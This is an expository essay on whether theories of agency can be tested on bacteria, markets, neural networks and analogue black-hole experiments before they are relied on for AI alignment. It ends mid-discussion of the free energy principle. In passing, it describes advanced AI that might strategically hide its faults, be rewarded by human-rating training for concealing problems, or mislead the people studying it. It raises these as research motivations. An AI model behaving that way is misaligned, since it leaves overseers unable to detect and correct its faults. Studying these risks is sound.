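# Testing theories of agency in other fields before relying on them for AI alignment

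## The claim, and why alignment researchers look to other fields

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Agent foundations is the branch of alignment research that looks for a theory of agency, which is a general and usually mathematical account of what goals, beliefs and choices are and which systems have them. Researchers hope to use such a theory to work out in advance what goals an advanced AI system could develop, where to look for them inside the system, and how to change them.

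Theories of agency are hard to test because they ultimately have to hold for advanced AI (the target system), which researchers cannot yet study, or cannot study safely. Some researchers therefore propose to check these theories first in a test field, meaning a field outside alignment where evidence already exists. Bacteria, financial markets and trained neural networks all behave in some respects as if they had goals, so a general theory of agency should work on them too. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has published his research plan around the end of each year since 2021, defends the idea most explicitly. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview about his research programme, lists agency in E. coli and agency in financial markets as its first two topics.

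Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) divides what a theory of agency must specify about a system into representation (what the high-level parts of an agent are), interfaces (what passes between those parts and the surroundings) and embedding (which physical stuff makes up each part). This is easy for a thermostat. Its parts are a set temperature and a measured one, its interfaces are a sensor and a switch, and an engineer can point to the dial that holds the set temperature. Nobody can yet do the same for a person or a large neural network. Even the word "goal" has no agreed meaning. Some theorems assign values to the outcomes of bets, AI researchers often assign them to whole states of the world, and people seem to care about things like trees and friends, which are items in their own picture of the world.

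### Coherence theorems and selection theorems

The best-known results in the area are coherence theorems. A coherence theorem is a proof that a system that avoids certain self-defeating choices must act like an expected utility maximiser. This means it acts as if it gave each outcome a numerical value and chose the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability.

Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one they prefer. Starting with an apple, they pay a cent for a cherry, another for a banana, and a third for an apple. They end up with an apple again, three cents poorer. This can't happen to someone whose preferences follow numerical values, because the apple's number would have to be larger than itself. A similar argument applies to probabilities. If someone pays 60 cents for a ticket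 worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, they spend $1.20 and receive $1.00 whether or not it rains. Someone willing to both buy and sell at their stated prices avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to a dollar, just as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to one.

*Selection Theorems* gives the general claim that any strategy which no other strategy dominates is equivalent, in behaviour only, to maximising expected utility. The proof does not show that the probabilities and utilities exist anywhere inside the system, and it assumes a ready-made list of bets, which a bacterium in a pond does not have. Wentworth regards both as serious shortcomings for a theory of real agents.

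A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent a selection process (evolution, training, market competition) tends to produce. The Kelly criterion, a rule for the size of bets, is one that Wentworth lists. Suppose many gamblers bet again and again, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and each always stakes the same fraction *f* of their wealth on heads. In the long run a gambler's wealth grows at an average logarithmic rate per bet of

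0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest at *f* = 0.2. A gambler who stakes a fifth gains about 2 per cent a bet. One who stakes half loses about 3 per cent a bet, although every single bet is in their favour. After enough rounds the gamblers who stake about a fifth hold nearly all the money, whether they did the calculation or just had the habit. Wentworth counts coherence theorems as selection theorems too, on the ground that a dominated strategy should, other things equal, lose out to the strategy that dominates it.

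These results are well suited to testing because they do not depend on what the agent is made of. If a population of microbes meets the conditions of a selection theorem, the theorem's conclusion should hold for the microbes, and researchers can check this by observing them.

### Why the target system gives so little feedback

Engineers mostly learn by building something, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes several ways this loop could break for advanced AI. The system might strategically hide its faults. It might improve itself so fast that developers get only one attempt at the dangerous version and can learn little about it from weaker ones. Training on human ratings can also reward a system for hiding problems, since raters can only penalize the problems they notice. In each of these cases, more rounds of building and fixing help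 little, because a problem nobody noticed in the first ten rounds will probably go unnoticed in the next ten.

Alex Altair, another researcher in agent foundations, put the obstacle more bluntly in *Agent foundations* (2025). He cannot experiment on powerful agents because they do not exist, and he would not want to create one for an experiment that could be fatal. He also did not think that the models of 2025 displayed the phenomenon he wants to understand. That judgement may become outdated, and people who study current models may well disagree with it, but his point about danger does not depend on when he made it.

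Wentworth answers with an analogy. An engineer in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible would have done better to study materials and how beams bear loads, and assemble a tower near the end, than to build a series of ever taller towers. In alignment, bacteria and simulated physical systems would take the place of the beams. The analogy is good up to a point. A beam in a workshop obeys the same mechanics as a beam in a tower, but a sceptic will want to know whether a bacterium and an advanced AI have that much in common.

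### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth first set out the plan in 2021. He wanted to start by clearing up what he called fundamental confusions about agency, and then build an AI that correctly learns human values. He contrasted alignment researchers with people who launch satellites, who know what the subproblems are, which approximations hold and which details they can ignore, and can expect all this to remain true for the next mission. By confusion, he meant that alignment researchers had answers to such questions, but probably none that would still hold for a different system.

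His list of open questions mixes fields freely:

- Is E. coli an agent? Does it have a world model (an internal structure that a system uses to predict its surroundings), and if so, what is it? Does it have a utility function, or some other kind of goal?
- Does a given trained neural network contain smaller agents, and what do they want?
- Given some physical system, which agents are in it, and what are they optimising for?
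- Given two agents with quite different world models, how could one tell whether the first is trying to help the second?
- Given an atom-by-atom scan of a human brain and its surroundings, and unlimited computing power, how would one calculate what the person values?

The questions about the bacterium and the neural network have the same form, so a method that answers one should at least be worth trying on the other. The bacterium has the advantage that biologists have already studied its internal workings in detail.

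Wentworth concluded from this that the more general theory should be easier to find. A researcher who theorises only about future AI has almost no data, while one who theorises about agents in general can use everything that biology, economics and machine learning have recorded about existing agent-like systems. The general theory should also be more useful, because it is more likely to hold for whatever design AI developers turn to next. He wrote that an approximation fitted to one class of neural networks would probably fail on bacteria, and that it was debatable whether it would even apply to later AI architectures. He went further in a discussion at the end of 2024, saying that he worried more about findings on today's networks failing to carry over to future ones than about theory drifting away from deep learning, and that using evidence from elsewhere was the only way to do work that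 would still be relevant.

A theory can be true of everything from microbes to stock exchanges and still imply very little about any of them, so applying to many systems is a modest achievement. The interesting theories apply widely and also rule something out. Wentworth himself gives the example of logical induction, a theory developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. He thought it would probably apply to E. coli, but he did not expect it to reveal much about the bacterium beyond what the older coherence theorems already imply.

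By the time of Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the subject had narrowed from agency to abstraction. A natural abstraction is a summary of a system that many different observers would arrive at because of how the system is built. According to the update, insofar as abstraction is natural, researchers can learn about it by studying many ordinary physical systems and checking how the mathematics applies to them. In a box of gas, for example, collisions between molecules quickly wipe out nearly all information about their starting positions. After a short time, a human, an alien and a superintelligence can all predict the gas's behavior only from its energy, number of particles and volume. This is due to the physics of the gas, which anyone can study without an advanced AI.

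The sentence begins with "insofar", which is an important condition. If some concepts depend on the architecture of the mind that uses them, then tests on gases and crystals will give no feedback about those concepts. A commenter on the 2025 update raised this objection, arguing that love and humour may be natural concepts for humans but much less natural for an AI. The objection is a difficult one for the method because such concepts are close to what people want an aligned AI to understand. Even if it is right, the physical tests still test the mathematics, but success in them would cover fewer concepts.

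### Source, filter or licence

"Test your theory in other fields" can express at least three claims of very different strength, and they are easy to confuse.

The weakest version of the claim is that other fields are a source of ideas. *Selection Theorems* advises newcomers to study evolved agents from as many angles as possible, including machine learning, economics and biology, and then to try to generalise what they find. For instance, animals that stay fixed in one place do not usually develop brains, and this might generalise to a theorem about agents. Wentworth's own work on agents with several internal subagents began when he tried, and failed, to apply coherence theorems to financial markets. Hardly anyone objects to borrowing ideas, but the same commenter on the 2025 update objected to how Wentworth did it. The commenter accused him of leaping from a few examples straight to a general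 theory, a mistake Francis Bacon had found in the Aristotelians, and recommended slow, detailed study of particular cases first.

A stronger claim is that a theory of agency is wrong or unfinished if it fails on bacteria or markets, where it ought to apply. Wentworth's texts support this claim too. In 2021 he wrote that if a theory does not work in practice, its authors are still confused. *Selection Theorems* recommends checking existing theorems on real systems and adds that this is "most useful when it fails". He has also reported failures of his own. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes his search for a simple probabilistic model inside a set of equations, developed from experiments, for how E. coli steers by chemical signals. The answer was so badly underdetermined that he concluded his definition of an embedded agent lacked some necessary constraints. *The Plan* (2022) reports that he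 and a colleague tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, and that this "basically did not work", while a more limited calculation on an image-generating network went well. In the same update he noted that theory had advanced faster than he expected and practice more slowly. He called this pattern a potential red flag for a theory becoming disconnected from reality, but judged the gap too small to worry about yet.

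Wentworth himself warns in the 2023 plan that the filter is limited, because empirical feedback can at best reveal a bad choice of concepts and mostly doesn't show researchers how to fix it. He adds that they may not even notice the bad choice if they aren't measuring what they think they are measuring.

The strongest claim is that success in other fields justifies trusting a theory about advanced AI. On this view, a successful test on bacteria would count as a reason to deploy an AI system. Some of Wentworth's remarks lean this way, but none goes that far. *Selection Theorems* says that a successful check helps theorists be sure they have not missed anything. In 2021 he expected that once a theory had worked in a few applications, many more would follow much more easily, as happened with solid-state electronics after the first field-effect transistor. The 2024 remark that evidence from other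 places is the only way to stay relevant implies that such evidence is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

Two of his other views count against treating success in biology as a licence to apply a theory to AI. He has said that he expects researchers to be able to understand the agency of E. coli without fully understanding human agency, but not the other way round. If he is right, failure to explain a bacterium counts against a theory of human-like agents, but a theory that explains the bacterium may still leave out most of what matters in a human. Tests in biology can therefore filter out theories, but passing them isn't enough to justify relying on a theory elsewhere. He also wants explanations that show *why* a property appears. His usual example is modularity, the tendency of evolved and trained systems to fall into semi-independent parts. A curve fitted to measurements of modularity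 across many networks would probably work well until somebody built a network unlike those in the sample. He wants an argument, close to a proof, that states the conditions under which modularity appears, so that a reader can check whether a new system meets them. On that view, applying a theory to AI is justified by checking that the AI meets the theory's conditions. Repeated success in biology makes it more credible that the theorist's argument is right, but doesn't show that the AI meets those conditions.

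### Was MIRI doing something else?

Wentworth contrasted his approach with that of MIRI, which had worked slowly on agent foundations for years. He expected to go faster because, in his view, MIRI had put understanding agents in general second. It started instead from a list of properties it wanted an AI to have, such as values that stay stable when the system modifies itself, or corrigibility (letting people correct it or shut it down without resistance).

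Wentworth's main example is the problem of tiling agents, in which researchers try to model agents that make copies of themselves. This looks to him like the beginning of a model of evolution. Researchers could make the copies slightly imperfect, work out how selection affects them, and compare the result with how evolution actually behaves. MIRI had instead framed the problem in terms of formal proof systems that prove things about their successors. He argued that nobody would choose that as the natural way to describe evolution.

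Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed with this history. He divided MIRI's work into three periods, with almost entirely different people in each, and said that all three had aimed at agency in general. He took the proof-based models as evidence of this, because researchers who cared about one specific kind of agent would have thrown out models that so plainly look nothing like real agents. In his view, MIRI kept them because it could prove things about them and cared little about what an agent is made of. He added that, as far as he remembered, *Embedded Agency*, a document that sums up much of this work, did not mention AI before it was edited.

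Wentworth accepted most of this. He agreed that a vision of the general theory lay behind MIRI's work, but maintained that for most of its history MIRI had not mainly been trying to find that theory. Garrabrant suspected that he and his colleagues put more weight than Wentworth did on agents that reason about themselves. His best reconstruction of the contrast was that MIRI worked on how agents ought to reason and Wentworth on how existing agents do, though he doubted that the two separate cleanly. Wentworth replied that people who start from the ideal tend to miss properties that selection produces in practice. One of his examples was the Kelly criterion, which describes very well which bettors prosper in suitable conditions, even if, as another researcher had argued, it is not a principle of ideal choice.

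The disagreement matters because, if MIRI had the same target as Wentworth, its slow progress is evidence that a general theory of agency is hard to find, which weakens the half of his argument about ease. Garrabrant's rough estimate was that Wentworth should give MIRI's record at least as much weight as he would give the same record from people who had done exactly his work for half as long. Garrabrant did not think this was a large correction, because MIRI had averaged only about four publicly visible researchers on the subject over a decade. Each said he endorsed the other's programme.

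Later events give reason for caution. In 2021 Wentworth thought he had a better than even chance of succeeding in time, and expected the field to settle on shared questions and tools within about five years. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope of that shift and put the chance of a good outcome below 50 per cent, though he thought his own results had far exceeded what he would have predicted in 2020. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic. With so few people working on it, slow progress is weak evidence either way.

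### Altair and the case against experiments

Altair argues in his essay that agent foundations doesn't need the kind of testing described so far, at least for now. He places the work somewhere between science and mathematics because it studies a real phenomenon with almost entirely mathematical methods. He finds it hard to think of an experiment that would bear on his daily work.

Altair argues that theorists of agency do not lack data. A chemist could never have guessed the laws of matter without experiments, because everyday observation fits too many possible laws. In AI, by contrast, people already know the underlying rules (the mathematics of computation, the learning algorithms) and want to know what follows from them. Altair thinks that decades of living among agents, plus intensive discussion with colleagues, have given him all the observations he needs, and that his remaining confusion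 is about how to understand them. His model is computability theory, where people with the right definition of computation could prove important results without further study of machines. They also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

The longest reply came from a commenter who thought this was badly wrong. The commenter argued that we need experiments to learn whether a piece of mathematics describes anything. Many elegant structures describe nothing in particular, but people remember only the few that turned out to be useful. Computation may be an unusually lucky case of an intuitive idea with a clean formal definition. The commenter added that Altair can test theories on humans and current AI models, and that a theory with no implications for either is a strange thing to rely on for the first dangerous AI. The commenter also said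 we lack data on how well the systems we want to align fit the description of an agent. Humans fit it in some respects and not in others.

Someone else defended Altair by listing concepts that began in thought rather than in the laboratory, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Turing's machines. The critic replied that the physical ideas on the list gained their standing when later experiments confirmed them. Both points seem right to me, because they describe different stages of the same work.

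Another commenter compared the field to string theory, arguing that both deal with conditions nobody can reach and make no testable predictions about the systems at hand. One researcher replied that he was trying to produce such predictions. Another said he had already predicted that large language models, without extra training, would do reasonably well at predicting sequences from the "universal distribution", an idealised mixture that favours data short programs can generate. Apparently they do. But he called the prediction's link to theory very loose, and many people with no theory of agency would also have expected large language models to pick up simple patterns, so its success is only weak evidence for the theory.

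Altair's later clarification narrows the dispute considerably, because he accepts the filter in principle but is postponing it. By "experiments" he meant something narrower than all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he intends to work out concrete ways to apply it. After a little over three years he does not have one yet, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years.

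Whether Wentworth can safely postpone testing depends on whether he has chosen the right mathematical objects, and he concedes in the essay that he is not yet sure. A wrong choice can lead to years spent proving valid theorems about the wrong objects. An early check on a bacterium or a simulation is one way to catch the mistake. In the 2023 plan, he reports that coding a toy test takes days, while deciding what to try next takes much longer. A more ambitious check, an image editor that he and his collaborator David Lorell tried to build on their theory of abstraction, took three to four months around the start of 2024. It did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to regard the project as a mistake.

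## What a success in one field shows about another

Success with bacteria is evidence that a theory of agency will also work on an advanced AI only if there is some reason to expect the AI to be like bacteria in the relevant respect.

William Whewell, a nineteenth-century English philosopher of science, gave the classic account of why success in separate fields should count in a theory's favour. He used the term "consilience of inductions" for cases where a theory inferred from one class of facts also explains a quite different class. Newton, for example, inferred gravitation from the motions of the moon and planets, and found that it also explained the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Whewell thought a false theory was very unlikely to succeed in this way. His other main example, the wave theory of light, supports that view less well, because physicists kept its equations but later gave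 up the ether, the medium that was meant to carry the waves.

In both of Whewell's examples, scientists had observed all the facts in question, but alignment researchers want to draw conclusions about a system that nobody can observe. Philosophers of physics have been arguing about this kind of inference for about a decade, and their main example is the black hole.

### Black holes in a water tank

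In 1975 Stephen Hawking published a calculation implying that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation. Most theoretical physicists accept the result, but nobody has detected the radiation. Radiation from a black hole with the mass of the sun would be about a hundred million times colder than the microwave background that fills the sky. The philosopher Karim Thébault, in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), compares detecting it to seeing the heat of an ice cube against an exploding nuclear bomb.

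In 1981 the physicist William Unruh pointed out that sound in a moving fluid can behave like light near a black hole. If the fluid flows inward faster than sound travels through it, the flow drags outgoing sound waves back in. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, in the sense of "mute". Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, set out how close the match is. In the equations for sound, the important term is

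*c*² − *v*²,

where *c* is the speed of sound and *v* the speed of the fluid. In one standard description of a black hole, the same place is taken by

*c*² − 2*GM*/*r*,

where *c* is now the speed of light, *G* is Newton's constant, *M* is the black hole's mass and *r* is the distance from its centre. In both cases the horizon, the point of no return, lies where the term equals zero. If the fluid's speed rises towards the centre in proportion to 1/√*r*, and its density and speed of sound are the same everywhere, the two descriptions agree up to a constant factor. Unruh could then repeat Hawking's calculation for sound.

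The prediction was hard to test. For water flowing through a nozzle about a millimetre in radius, the radiation would be about a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, too cold to detect in water at room temperature. Silke Weinfurtner and her colleagues instead sent surface waves against a current that sped up over an obstacle, and the outgoing waves had the thermal pattern that Hawking's calculation predicts. However, they had to supply the incoming waves themselves, whereas a black hole should radiate spontaneously. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the spontaneous effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that it behaves as a single quantum fluid. He inferred it from correlations between pairs of sound particles on either side of the horizon.

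Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, thought the full effect had not yet been demonstrated repeatedly and without dispute. Even so, we can ask the philosophical question of whether success in such experiments should make anyone more confident that real black holes radiate.

### Why matching equations are not enough

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argue that an experiment on a fluid can support a conclusion about a black hole. They start from a model of the fluid and a model of the black hole that have the same mathematical form, each describing its system well enough under certain conditions. Experimenters cannot observe the effect of interest in the black hole, but they can set up the fluid and observe the effect's counterpart there. They may then infer that the black hole shows the effect too.

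This inference needs further support, because two systems can share an equation by coincidence. The paper uses an example from physics to explain what kind of support would help. Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electric force have the same form, since both forces weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose physicists could measure only electric forces and wanted to know whether they could learn anything about gravity from those measurements.

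Gravity and the electric force both follow an inverse-square law because space has three dimensions and both forces have massless carrier particles. This shared explanation means that successful tests of one law also support the other. In four-dimensional space, both forces would weaken with the cube of the distance. The weak nuclear force has heavy carriers and does not follow the inverse-square law even in three dimensions. Physicists can therefore use the explanation to judge when a result for one force carries over to another. The explanation also rests on quantum field theory, which physicists have tested independently of either law.

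Any reason to extend laboratory results to black holes must address a flaw in Hawking's calculation. When physicists trace the radiation back to the horizon, its wavelengths become so short that the theory behind the calculation no longer applies. The same problem arises in a fluid, where the calculation involves sound waves shorter than the distance between molecules. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed that, under certain assumptions, the unknown physics at these tiny scales makes almost no difference to the radiation. Philosophers call this a universality argument, because it gives a reason to expect the same effect in systems made of very different materials. Successful experiments in water, in condensates and with light would each support it. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) points out that even defenders of these experiments think the results can confirm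 Hawking's prediction only if there is independent evidence that the radiation is this insensitive to small-scale physics.

A theory of agency's success in one field is evidence about another only if the two share a mechanism, meaning a cause that operates in both. An obvious candidate is selection against waste, which occurs in evolution, markets and training. If a selection theorem derives some feature of agents from this pressure, then finding the feature in bacteria is some evidence that it will appear in an AI, provided that the pressure on the AI is strong enough and has the form the theorem assumes. Fitting the same equation to both systems does not show that either condition holds.

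### The argument in probabilities

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues turned the argument into a calculation about degrees of belief. Let X be the claim that tiny-scale physics makes no significant difference to the radiation, and let M be the claim that Hawking's model is adequate for black holes. If X is irrelevant to M, seeing the effect in a fluid leaves the probability of M where it was, however well the equations match. If X makes both the black-hole model and the fluid model more likely to be adequate, then seeing the effect raises the probability of M by

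*x*(1 − *x*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)(*e*₁ − *e*₀) / P(E).

Here *x* is the initial probability of X. The probability of M is *m*₁ if X is true and *m*₀ if it is false. The probability of seeing the effect in the fluid is *e*₁ if X is true and *e*₀ if it is false. P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the effect. The gain is zero if any factor in the numerator is zero. For instance, if physicists were already certain of X, they could learn nothing new about it from the experiment, and so nothing new about black holes by this route.

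In the same analysis, each success with another kind of fluid raises confidence in M, but the total gain can never exceed (1 − *x*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀). If *m*₁ − *m*₀ is 0.8, a physicist who begins 60 per cent sure of X can gain at most 32 percentage points of confidence in M, and one who begins 90 per cent sure can gain at most 8. In the paper's numerical example, anyone who starts out thinking X more likely than not gets most of the available gain from three or four successful experiments.

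Their last result is that, other things being equal, experimenters learn more about black holes from a fluid whose basic physics they are less sure of. Seeing an outcome changes their beliefs less when they were already fairly confident it would happen. They would therefore learn more from superfluid helium-3 than from a Bose–Einstein condensate, which physicists understand better.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

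Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reject the whole inference. They argue that fluid experiments can support the claim that anything Hawking's model describes accurately will radiate, but can support the claim that actual black holes radiate only if the model describes them accurately. The 2017 argument assumes that it does, although physicists wanted evidence about black holes because nobody knows whether this is true.

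Crowther and colleagues think the Bayesian version has the same fault in a milder form, because making X relevant to M already assumes that black holes probably belong with the fluids. They find it absurd that, under this version, enough laboratory work could make physicists ever more certain that black holes radiate "without ever looking at a black hole!"

They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist thinks that anything organised in the right way is conscious, and so might think that the population of China, suitably organised, could be conscious as a whole. A dualist thinks this very unlikely. Observing thousands of conscious humans should not change the dualist's mind, because the dualist never doubted that humans are conscious. The two disagree about whether human consciousness is evidence about organised populations.

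Crowther and colleagues also doubt Unruh and Schützhold's universality argument. It assumes that one state of motion is physically special at the smallest scales, and experiments on relativity make this unlikely except under strict conditions.

Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, reply that the same objection would apply to all learning from experience. Someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero can't gain evidence for it. For example, someone who has seen a white raven will not come to believe that all ravens are black, however many black ones they see afterwards. So fluid experiments are no worse than other experiments in requiring a physicist to first think Hawking radiation possible.

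Evans and Thébault see a more reasonable worry about whether anyone may reason from one type of system to another at all. They propose testing this kind of reasoning where the results can be checked. Physicists can find an effect in one medium, predict it in a second medium of a different type, and then look for it. A record of correct predictions supports the method without assuming anything about black holes. Evans and Thébault call this inductive triangulation, which means supporting one way of generalising with evidence from another. Agency researchers could similarly use a theory that worked in one field to make predictions about another before examining it.

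The sun's core, like a black hole, is hidden from us, since no light from it reaches us directly. Yet physicists know what happens there. They developed a theory from nuclear reactions in laboratories on Earth and checked it against the brightness of stars and the amounts of the different elements. Later they detected neutrinos, particles that escape straight from the core. The first count, in 1968, did not match the theory. Measurements agreed with it only after physicists realised that neutrinos change type on the way and built detectors sensitive to the other types. Evans and Thébault consider the theory well supported before the neutrino measurements and established after them.

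The sun was an easier case than a black hole. Physicists have strong reasons to think that a nuclear reaction on Earth is the same kind of thing as one in the sun, and they eventually got evidence from the core itself by detecting its neutrinos. Evans and Thébault regard the difference as one of degree. They concede that even a wide range of successful fluid experiments, backed by stronger universality arguments, would not establish Hawking radiation beyond reasonable doubt. For a physicist who gives those arguments little credence, they say, no number of experiments could make the conclusion well supported.

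The remaining dispute is about one term in the gain formula, *m*₁ − *m*₀, the difference X makes to black holes. Fluid experiments change the probability of X but not this difference, which physicists have to estimate from general relativity, astronomy and whatever else they know about black holes. Crowther and colleagues are right about this, and more laboratory work will not help. Their objection limits how much confidence the experiments can give, but it does not show that the difference is zero. Anyone who thinks, on other grounds, that it is greater than zero should become somewhat more confident after a successful experiment.

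### A numerical illustration

The same reasoning applies to a theory of agency. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose researchers give the theory a probability of 0.2 of being true in any particular field, including advanced AI. They test it in a field they can examine. The test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the theory is true there, and 0.1 if it is false. With probability *u*, there is a shared mechanism that makes the theory true in every field or in none. Otherwise, its truth in one field is independent of its truth in the others.

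Before the test, the probability of a positive result is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

After a positive result, the probability that the theory is true in the test field is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. If there is a shared mechanism, it is also 0.69 for the AI. If there isn't, the researchers have learned nothing about the AI and the figure stays at 0.2. The probability that the theory is true of the AI is therefore

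0.69*u* + 0.2(1 − *u*).

For the same experiment and result, this comes to 0.69 if *u* is 1, 0.45 if *u* is 0.5, and 0.25 if *u* is 0.1.

A negative result works the same way, lowering the probability that the theory is true in the test field to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. With *u* at 0.5, the probability that it is true of the AI falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. The theory is then very unlikely to be right as a general account of agency, since it has almost certainly failed in one of the fields it was meant to cover. It might still be right about AI, because the test field may have been different.

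Now suppose that the researchers test the theory in two fields and succeed in both. With a shared mechanism, the probability of this is

0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.17.

Without one, it is 0.26², or about 0.07. Two successes are thus about two and a half times as likely if there is a shared mechanism, and they raise *u* from 0.5 to about 0.72. (A single success leaves *u* unchanged, because its probability is 0.26 either way.) If there is a shared mechanism, the theory is now true of the AI with probability 0.162/0.17, or about 0.95. Altogether the figure for the AI is

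0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.2 ≈ 0.74.

The table gives the probability that the theory is true of the AI for different starting values of *u*.

| Initial *u* | One failure | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

If *u* starts at 0.1, even two successes leave the researchers less confident about the AI than one success does when *u* starts at 0.5. The case for a shared mechanism therefore matters as much as the result when researchers choose a test field. If that case is weak, looking for a stronger one may be more useful than running another experiment.

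### Why the test fields should differ from one another

The second success helped so much partly because the two fields were independent unless a shared mechanism linked them. Suppose instead that the fields are two closely related species of bacteria, and that the theory must be true of both or neither. Two successes are then just as likely without a mechanism that extends to AI as with one, so *u* stays at 0.5. The probability for the AI rises only to 0.58, compared with 0.74 for two unrelated fields. The second species mostly helps rule out a mistake in the first test.

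Failures are also informative when results differ between fields. If *u* starts at 0.5, a success in one field and a failure in another return the probability for the AI to exactly 0.2 and lower *u* to about 0.32. The researchers are no more confident about the AI than when they started, but they have some evidence that results do not carry over easily between fields.

The illustration overstates what successes in other fields can show. With enough successes, its formulas would make researchers almost certain about the AI, and Crowther and colleagues found the same kind of certainty about black holes absurd. The formulas give this result because they leave out a third possibility, that a mechanism links all the test fields but does not extend to AI. For instance, cells and gases do not try to mislead the people who study them, but an advanced AI might.

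Suppose researchers give this possibility a probability of 0.25, give a mechanism that does include AI another 0.25, and give independence the remaining 0.5. As successes pile up, independence becomes very unlikely, but the other two possibilities predict the same results in every test field and stay equally likely. The probability that the theory is true of the AI then approaches

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6,

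and no number of further successes in those fields can take it any higher. A new test field can help if it shares the feature that might set AI apart, such as the capacity to mislead an observer. Otherwise the researchers need evidence about the AI itself, for example measurements during training that show whether the selection pressure in their theorem is actually present.

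## How to choose a prediction that the theory could fail

In the numerical example above, a false theory had only a one-in-ten chance of passing its test. If a false theory passes as often as a true one, a pass doesn't change the probability that the theory is true, no matter how many fields the researchers test it in. This is a particular danger with theories of agency, because several of them are flexible enough to describe nearly anything a system might do.

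### Any behaviour maximises something

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that an observer can truthfully describe any system as maximising expected utility. An observer who knows what the system will do after every possible history can define a utility function *U*(*h*, *a*) that is 1 if *a* is the action the system takes after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system then gets 1 at every step, and a system that behaved differently would get less. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximises a utility function that rewards those exact twitches.

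The coherence theorems don't prevent this. Most of their conditions concern gambles, so an observer who sees only definite actions with definite results can't check them. The remaining condition is that preferences must not run in circles, and the observer can always satisfy it by assuming that the agent prefers the history that actually happened to all others. For example, the fruit trader who paid three cents to get back the same apple may enjoy trading fruit enough to prefer that history to keeping the money.

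Shah used his construction to argue against the idea that a highly intelligent AI must be goal-directed because it will be coherent, but it matters just as much for tests in other fields. "E. coli maximises a utility function" is true whatever the bacterium does, so no experiment can count for or against it until the theorist limits what the utility may depend on.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows the effect of such a limit. An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, and its utility depends only on the state it ends in. Suppose it can get from any state to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. Since it neither leaves A for B nor leaves B for A, the two must be worth the same to it. This holds for every pair of states, so the agent can only be maximising a utility function that values all final states equally, which amounts to having no goal. The restricted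 theory therefore rules out always staying put as a way of pursuing any goal. If the theorist may also assign rewards along the way, every pattern of behaviour can again be optimal.

To use this result, an observer has to start the agent in several places, because someone who only saw it sit in A could conclude that it likes A. Economists check shoppers' purchases for consistency in a similar way. The theorem also assumes a world without uncertainty, and a real organism may care about what happens on the way as well as at the end. When a system fails the test, the theorist can say that the utility function covered the wrong things, unless they chose what it covers before looking at the behaviour.

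Defenders of coherence arguments reply that evolution and training supply the restriction by themselves because they reward results. For example, animals that spend their energy running in circles leave fewer offspring. This is plausible, but the coherence theorems don't cover what selection rewards, so the claim needs its own evidence.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a theory that raises the same problem on a much larger scale. According to his free energy principle, perception, learning and action in every living thing amount to minimising one quantity, called variational free energy:

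*F* = E[ln *Q*(*s*) − ln *P*(*o*, *s*)].

Here *o* is what the organism senses and *s* is the hidden state of the world that causes it. *P* is the organism's generative model, meaning its assumptions about how likely each hidden state is and what sensations it would produce. *Q* is the organism's current belief about the hidden state, and E takes the average over that belief. The same quantity can also take the form

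*F* = −ln *P*(*o*) + *D*,

where −ln *P*(*o*) measures how surprising the sensation is under the model, and *D*, which is never negative, measures how far *Q* lies from the belief that Bayes' rule would give. An organism can lower *F* by improving its beliefs, which reduces *D*, or by acting so that it gets less surprising sensations.

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, illustrates this in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose someone predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. If their hand is empty, they can revise the prediction or pick up the cup, and either removes the error. By itself, reducing prediction error would only drive an animal to make its surroundings more predictable, not to eat or mate. Friston and his colleagues therefore add "fixed priors", predictions that the animal cannot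 revise. An animal with a fixed prediction of its normal body temperature can't remove the error by expecting to be cold, so it has to warm up.

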